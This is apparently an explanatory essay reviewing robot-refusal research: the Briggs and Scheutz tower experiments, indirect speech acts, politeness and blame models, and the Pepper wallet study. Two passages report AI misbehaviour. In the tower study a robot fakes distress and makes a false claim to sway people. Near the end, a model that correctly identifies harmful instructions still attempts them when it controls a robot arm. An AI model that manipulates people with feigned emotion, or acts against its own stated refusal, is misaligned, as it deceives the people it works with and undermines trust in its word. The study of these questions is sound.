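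A better predictor was whether people thought the robot was "supposed to" knock down the red tower. In the study that compared humanoid and wheeled robots, those who toppled it averaged 7.7 on a nine-point scale and those who spared it averaged 3.9. The survey had at least 37 questions, so a few differences would probably appear by chance, but this one (p = .0008) would remain significant after correcting for that. When Briggs and colleagues asked what "supposed to" meant here, 15 of the 27 participants mentioned the demands of the task. When asked the same about obeying instructions in general, around 13 said that people had designed or programmed the robot to obey. One person who thought the robot had feelings still said that it "should default to my commands".

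Participants answered these questions after the task, so cause and effect are hard to separate. Someone who has just made a sobbing robot destroy its tower has a motive to decide that destroying it was the robot's job. Participants who kept insisting also saw the robot give in, which may have made it seem more like a machine under someone's control.

Briggs suggested to Mirsky that some of the people who relented may have stopped trying because, after several refusals, they concluded that the robot's programming would never let it obey. They could have done so without feeling sympathy or believing that the robot has a mind. Someone who sees the robot as having a lot of agency may insist all the more, believing that a subordinate has to do its job whether it likes it or not. Both patterns would weaken any link between perceived agency and mercy.

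The participants' explanations only modestly support this idea. Six of the seven people who spared the tower in the humanoid and wheeled study gave a reason. Five mentioned guilt, unease or the robot's distress, and one doubted that it would ever comply. In the 2015 experiment, four of the six people who explained themselves after a spoken protest cited the emotional display. After a written protest, 10 of 11 cited the robot's reluctance, which could mean either that they respected its wishes or that they thought it pointless to continue. Briggs and colleagues suggested varying the number of refusals to see when people decide that a robot will never comply, which would test the explanation far better than a survey.

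### Distress as a tool

One participant in the early experiments wrote afterwards, "This human is marginally more susceptible to robotic emotional manipulation than I had expected." The method is flawed because it relies on this manipulation. Unlike the table-edge robot, which gave a reason that reflected what its software had found, the tower robot claimed pride and distress that it did not have. It also said the tower had taken a long time to build, when it had placed only the last can. The same script would work as well if the robot were wrong about the order, or if its owner had bad reasons for wanting people to leave something alone.

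Briggs and Scheutz raise much of this themselves. They warn that such displays can upset people and encourage one-sided attachments, which may isolate lonely people further. Eventually, people might put a robot's interests ahead of those of a person or animal that can actually suffer. They ask designers to weigh these harms against the harm a display might prevent. In Scientific American, they also warn that a company could use an owner's bond with a robot to sell products.

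Later experiments, described in Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy*, make these worries more concrete. People chose between shaking a robot and doing a boring task. The experiments were part of Marieke Wieringa's doctoral research, which Radboud University summarised in *Can you feel sorry for a robot?*, a statement released before she defended her thesis in November 2024. According to the statement, most people had no problem shaking a silent robot but chose the boring task once the robot made pitiful sounds. Participants also felt guiltier about mistreating a robot that acted distressed. The statement gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. Sparing the robot in these experiments meant doing a boring task, whereas people in the tower task could spare the red tower and still complete the assignment.

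People can feel this guilt without being convinced that a robot suffers. In *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments, with 429 and 677 people, using written stories about a robot called George. In one version, its caretaker stabs a scalpel into its sensors. Readers rated George as more capable of pain when the caretaker harmed it. The researchers found no evidence that this effect was stronger when the story described a robot that could detect and show emotions. But reading about a robot's abilities is very different from hearing it cry, so real sounds might still matter more.

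Wieringa imagines a company selling a new version of the Tamagotchi virtual pet that owners have to pay to feed. She wants governments to regulate when robots and chatbots may express emotions, but she opposes a complete ban. Most of her participants thought a robot should respond realistically to mistreatment, because this signals that violence is not acceptable. A respondent in *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots* similarly worried that people might mistreat a robot that could not express negative emotions. This is a reasonable defence of a robot that cries out when someone hits it, but a weaker defence of one that sobs to get its way in a disagreement, because a person deciding whether an order is wrong needs to know the robot's reason for objecting.

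Briggs and Scheutz proposed testing a plainer protest, in which the robot says that it is unethical to destroy another agent's property, to find out whether emotional, human-like objections dissuade people more than matter-of-fact ones. If the plain version worked nearly as well, there would be little justification for making the robot sob. None of the tower experiments up to 2015 compared the two.

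They also caution that a protest that works in a laboratory may not produce ethical behaviour on a battlefield. They doubt that many of their participants, who had almost nothing to gain by toppling the red tower, would have spared it if offered a sizeable sum of money to topple it. Pressure from an authority could also lead people to override a robot's protest. Horstmann and colleagues describe a robot version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants gave electric shocks to a robot that begged them to stop while an experimenter urged them on. The participants felt uncomfortable and showed compassion for the robot, but all of them went up to the maximum voltage.

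## How a robot should read an indirect order and word its refusal

A robot must recognise an order before it can refuse it, but people often phrase orders as questions or remarks. Someone who asks "Can you sweep the floor?" usually wants the robot to do it. Linguists call this an indirect speech act because the intended meaning differs from the literal one, which here is a question about the robot's abilities. The robot must also word its refusal carefully, since a "no" can offend. Briggs and Scheutz were working on both problems before they built the robot that would not walk off the table. That robot's checks began only after other software had worked out what the speaker wanted.

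### Rules for stock phrases, plans for the rest

*A Hybrid Architectural Approach to Understanding and Appropriately Generating Indirect Speech Acts* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2013) combines two existing methods. For stock phrases, the robot uses fixed rules that link a wording in a given context to what the speaker means by it. It can therefore take "Can you get me a coffee?" as a request for coffee without working this out from the speaker's aims, which would take a lot of computing for no benefit. No list of phrases covers everything, so the robot interprets other wordings by reasoning about plans.

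In their example, a robot looking for the mailroom asks a man called Bob whether he knows where it is. Bob could say yes, but he is more likely to say "It is the second door on the right" or "Follow me." The robot has already worked out several plans for reaching the mailroom, and it compares Bob's response with them. If he gives directions, he has skipped a step in the robot's current plan, so the robot skips that step too. If he says "Follow me," which belongs to a different plan, the robot switches to that plan and follows him. If his response fits no plan, he has probably misunderstood, and the robot should explain what it is trying to do.

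Briggs and Scheutz tried out two indirect answers to a question from the robot, the directions and "Follow me", in a simulator where a second simulated robot played Bob. An indirect order, such as "It's cold in here" from someone who wants the window closed, would have been a more relevant test for a robot that has to decide whether to obey.

The system also chose how the robot should phrase its own requests. Suppose a cleaning robot needs Bob's help to sweep a large room, and Alice is the supervisor who wants it swept. One of the robot's rules is that a janitor must take on the job of sweeping a floor if he believes his supervisor wants it swept. If the robot is only Bob's co-worker, its own wishes don't oblige him to do anything, but Alice's do, so it says, "Alice wants the floor swept."

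If the robot is Bob's manager, it can ask on its own authority and only needs to choose the wording. Each phrasing has a score for how offensive it could be, which is high for commands and low for questions and statements. The robot picks the most direct phrasing whose score is within the limit for that workplace. It asks "Can you sweep the floor?" where people expect politeness and says "Sweep the floor" where they expect directness, as in military or medical settings.

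Briggs and Scheutz class "Can you sweep the floor?" as inappropriate between co-workers of equal rank in either kind of workplace, because it claims an authority that the speaker lacks. This is odd, since colleagues often ask each other for help this way and can say no. Briggs and Scheutz acknowledge that people adopt other people's goals for complex reasons, but their example covers only obligation, not favours.

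### Do people talk to robots this way?

In 2013 Briggs and Scheutz were not sure that people would bother to be indirect with robots, which would mostly be their subordinates. Briggs, Williams and Scheutz (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Understand Indirect Speech Acts in Task-Based Interactions*, reported experimental evidence that they do, especially where social conventions are strong. They also described mechanisms that could handle every indirect form their participants had used. Their paper included an early analysis of data from a pretend restaurant, and the complete experiment appeared a year later in Williams, Thames and colleagues (2018), *Thank You for Sharing that Interesting Fact!*

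In that experiment, 49 people each gave three orders to a wheeled robot controlled by a hidden operator. About half ordered a meal from it, and the others told it to knock down towers of cans. The robot understood indirect orders for half of each group and took them literally for the rest. In the literal condition, a diner who said "I need a salad" would hear, "Thank you for sharing that interesting fact. Please tell me your order."

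Indirect orders made up 52% of the 295 utterances that concerned the task. That figure gives extra weight to people who had to keep rephrasing, and the average across participants was 46%. The average was 75% in the restaurant but only 16% with the towers. One diner made ten indirect requests for water before trying "My order is water", then used the same wording for the rest of the meal. People needed a median of six utterances to place their three orders with the robot that took them literally, compared with four for the other robot.

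The restaurant result may reflect habit more than courtesy towards a robot. Diners considered phrases such as "Could you...?" more appropriate than the tower group did, but they did not consider direct commands any less appropriate.

Another study suggests that people are less indirect when they think no human is involved. In *Differences in Interaction Patterns and Perception for Teleoperated and Autonomous Humanoid Robots*, Bennett, Williams and colleagues had 33 people teach both a person and a humanoid robot to rearrange boxes and cans. A human operator always controlled the robot, but the researchers told 17 participants that it was autonomous. Twelve of those 17 gave the person at least one indirect order, but only five gave the robot one. Among the 16 who knew about the operator, eight gave the person an indirect order and nine gave the robot one. This pattern just missed statistical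 significance (p = .053), and the share of orders that were indirect did not differ.

Coelho et al. (2026) had German speakers assemble an IKEA shelf with either a robotic arm or a human partner. Participants gave the arm more direct orders than they gave the human, but also more conventional indirect requests. If that holds elsewhere, fixed rules for stock phrases will be enough to interpret many indirect requests. *Reasoning Requirements for Indirect Speech Act Interpretation*, a follow-up from Tufts, describes the remaining cases, where meaning depends on context, as notoriously difficult to compute.

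### Answering both the question and the order

"Could you grab me a glass of water?" is an order worded as a question about ability, and the robot has to decide whether to answer the question too. Briggs and Scheutz compared several ways of replying in their 2017 paper *Strategies and Mechanisms to Enable Dialogue Agents to Respond Appropriately*. Many systems responded only to the order, which is brief, but psychologists had found that people think it more polite to address both meanings, as in "Yes. Here you go." Ignoring the question can also leave the speaker uninformed. For example, "Sorry, I am not permitted to serve coffee" does not tell people whether the robot could serve it if someone gave permission.

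Answering the literal question and then the implied request causes trouble when the robot has to refuse. A busy robot would reply to the request for water, "Yes. Sorry, I am busy with a higher priority task." The speaker hears the "yes" as a promise, which the robot takes back in its next sentence. In Briggs and Scheutz's solution, the robot notices that its two answers conflict and inserts a "but": "Yes. But now I am busy with a higher priority task." This makes it clearer that the "yes" was only about ability, though it still sounds stilted. Some questions, such as "Would you mind getting off my foot?", need no literal answer, and the robot should just do what is asked.

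Briggs and Scheutz thought the robot should ideally work out both answers, then choose its wording according to whether accuracy, detail, brevity or politeness mattered most. They had not built this and knew of no system that did it. They did build the version with "but" and demonstrated the software on a Nao. When a person asks the robot "Can you stop?" while it is turning, it says "Yes" and stops, whereas a purely literal machine would say "Yes" and keep turning. But the only order the Nao refuses in the published dialogue is a direct one, so it never uses the wording with "but".

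### Why "not done yet" sounds rude

Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, whose politeness theory underlies this work, use "face" for the public self-image that people want to protect. Negative face is a person's claim to act freely, without imposition. Positive face is a person's wish for others to approve of them and what they want. An order threatens negative face, and a criticism threatens positive face. Refusing an order on moral grounds can threaten both, because it obstructs the speaker's plan and expresses disapproval of it.

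The 2013 system scored requests mainly by how direct they were, so it treated every statement as fairly safe. A 2007 experiment by Gupta, Walker and Romano suggested that statements can be rude. People rated computer-generated requests from 1 (most rude) to 5 (most polite). "Could you possibly do X for me?" averaged 3.4, and "Do X" averaged 2.0. Scoring by directness would make the most indirect requests, such as "X is not done yet", the most polite, but they averaged only 1.8.

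Briggs and Scheutz (2014), in *Modeling Blame to Avoid Positive Face Threats in Natural Language Generation*, argue that such a remark spares the listener's negative face but damages their positive face, because it sounds like a complaint. "Yet" suggests that the speaker expected X by now, and a listener working on a shared task may conclude that the speaker thinks they promised to do it. In the model, a speaker strongly blames a listener who promised to do something by a certain time and was able to do it, but missed the deadline. "Do X" implies no broken promise and therefore no blame. The explanation is plausible, although the gap it has to explain is only 0.2 points.

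The model turns this into a number. Write H for the blame that the hearer will infer from the sentence and S for the blame that the speaker thinks the hearer deserves. A factor α represents how socially appropriate it is to express blame in the situation. The threat from blame is then:

Θ(blame) = H − α × S

The threat is the blame the hearer will infer minus the blame the hearer deserves, with the deserved blame first multiplied by α, the factor for appropriateness. Briggs and Scheutz suggest 9.0 for high blame and 4.5 for medium blame, as an illustration. Suppose the hearer will infer high blame but deserves only medium blame. If blame is fully appropriate, α is 1 and the threat is 9.0 − 4.5 = 4.5. If it is wholly inappropriate, as it might be when a subordinate criticises a superior, α is 0 and the threat is the full 9.0. The paper sets no values for α, so 1 and 0 are also only illustrations.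 The software would add the result to any other threats to positive or negative face. Briggs and Scheutz did not test the model on people.

The formula gives a negative threat when the speaker is lenient. If the hearer deserves high blame but infers only medium blame, and α is 1, the threat is 4.5 − 9.0 = −4.5. Adding this to the other threats would cancel out some of the rudeness elsewhere in the sentence. Leniency is therefore always an advantage in the model, but people sometimes think a robot is too lenient.

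### A hint and a wallet

Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019), in *Tact in Noncompliance*, tested the idea that a robot's refusal should be as harsh as the request is wrong. Jackson and Williams described the experiment again in their 2021 paper with Briggs and Scheutz. Online, 58 Americans watched videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot, teaching two students to play Battleship. One student leaves to take a phone call. The other asks Pepper either to give a hint about how to win or to check whether there is money in the absent student's wallet.

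Pepper responds with a mild question or a rebuke. It answers the wallet request with either "Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?" or "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!" Every participant saw all four combinations of request and reply, in varying orders, and rated the robot after each.

Pepper's average likeability fell after every combination, but the drop was clear only when it rebuked the student who wanted a hint. Participants also found that rebuke too harsh. They judged the mild reply to the wallet request not harsh enough, but the evidence for this was weaker. Briggs and colleagues conclude that a robot should choose milder wording when it is unsure, at least if the aim is to be liked. The experiment doesn't show which reply would better protect the wallet, because participants only watched videos that ended with Pepper's reply.

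In a follow-up with 118 participants, men liked a male-presenting robot more after it refused strongly, but liked a female-presenting robot less after it did the same. This is a good reason not to choose a robot's wording by likeability alone, because doing so would build the audience's prejudices into the robot.

Briggs and colleagues want a robot to consider the speaker's rank and who else is present, as well as severity, when it words a refusal. A robot could say that it would be a bad robot if it obeyed, or it could put much more blame on the speaker by saying that they are a bad person for asking. Briggs and colleagues expect a strong rebuke to work less well on someone who outranks the robot. In front of others, a strong rebuke may do more to reinforce the norm, but it also makes the speaker lose more face. They outlined an experiment with 72 combinations of conditions to test the effects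 of rank and audience.

Briggs helped develop a way for a robot to weigh considerations such as politeness and directness when choosing what to say. The software generates several candidate sentences, ranks them separately on each criterion, and merges the rankings, giving more weight to the criteria that matter most in the situation. How to set those weights remained an open question.

### Refusing openly

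Although Pepper's mild reply was a question, Briggs and colleagues advise against answering an improper order with a request for clarification. Earlier experiments by Jackson and Williams suggested that such questions can have a bad influence on the speaker and any bystanders. A robot that asks "Do you mean the black wallet?" implies that it will look inside once it knows which wallet to open. "Are you sure that you should be asking me?" does not imply this, though a determined student could answer "yes". Briggs and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say that a robot may need to ask questions if it is unsure whether an order breaks a norm. The two pieces of advice are compatible if the robot asks when it is unsure and refuses when it is sure that the order breaks a norm.

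A robot that pretends to accept an order and then doesn't carry it out deceives the speaker, and Briggs and colleagues warn that people may lose trust in such a robot, or stop using it, once they find out. An open refusal also lets the speaker answer the robot's objection, as Donovan does in the rewritten "Runaround", or give the job to someone else. A speaker who thinks the robot has agreed may not discover that the job is undone until it is too late.

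### Should a language model write the refusal?

Briggs and colleagues also concluded from the wallet experiment that a neural network alone should not decide what a robot says. Writing in 2021, they described models such as GPT-3 as combining snippets of training text regardless of whether the result was accurate or moral. They warned against purely neural text generation in any human-robot interaction, because people are sensitive to the wording of a refusal and many robots work in risky settings or with vulnerable people.

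The experiment shows that wording matters, but it did not compare sentences from a language model with sentences from hand-written rules. Rules can also produce tactless sentences. For example, the 2013 system scored politeness by sentence type, so it would have treated "X is not done yet" as inoffensive.

Their description of language models is also out of date. When Grover asked GPT-6 Astra directly, it distinguished harmful instructions from harmless ones without a mistake. A system that only recombined text, with no regard for its moral content, would be very unlikely to do that.

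But the same model had attempted the harmful actions when it was controlling the robot arm. This supports a different version of the warning, that a well-phrased refusal is of little use if the robot then does what it refused to do.

Sun, Alt and Grover's robot experiments measured whether models refused, but not how tactfully they did it. People could easily rate a current model's replies to the hint and wallet requests alongside Pepper's question and rebuke. If the model did well, a robot could use it for the wording and leave the decision to explicit rules, much as SafeGate does. The model would receive the decision and the reason for it, and a final check would confirm that its sentence still contained the refusal and that reason. This would meet Briggs and colleagues' demand for explicit principles without anyone having to write every refusal by hand.
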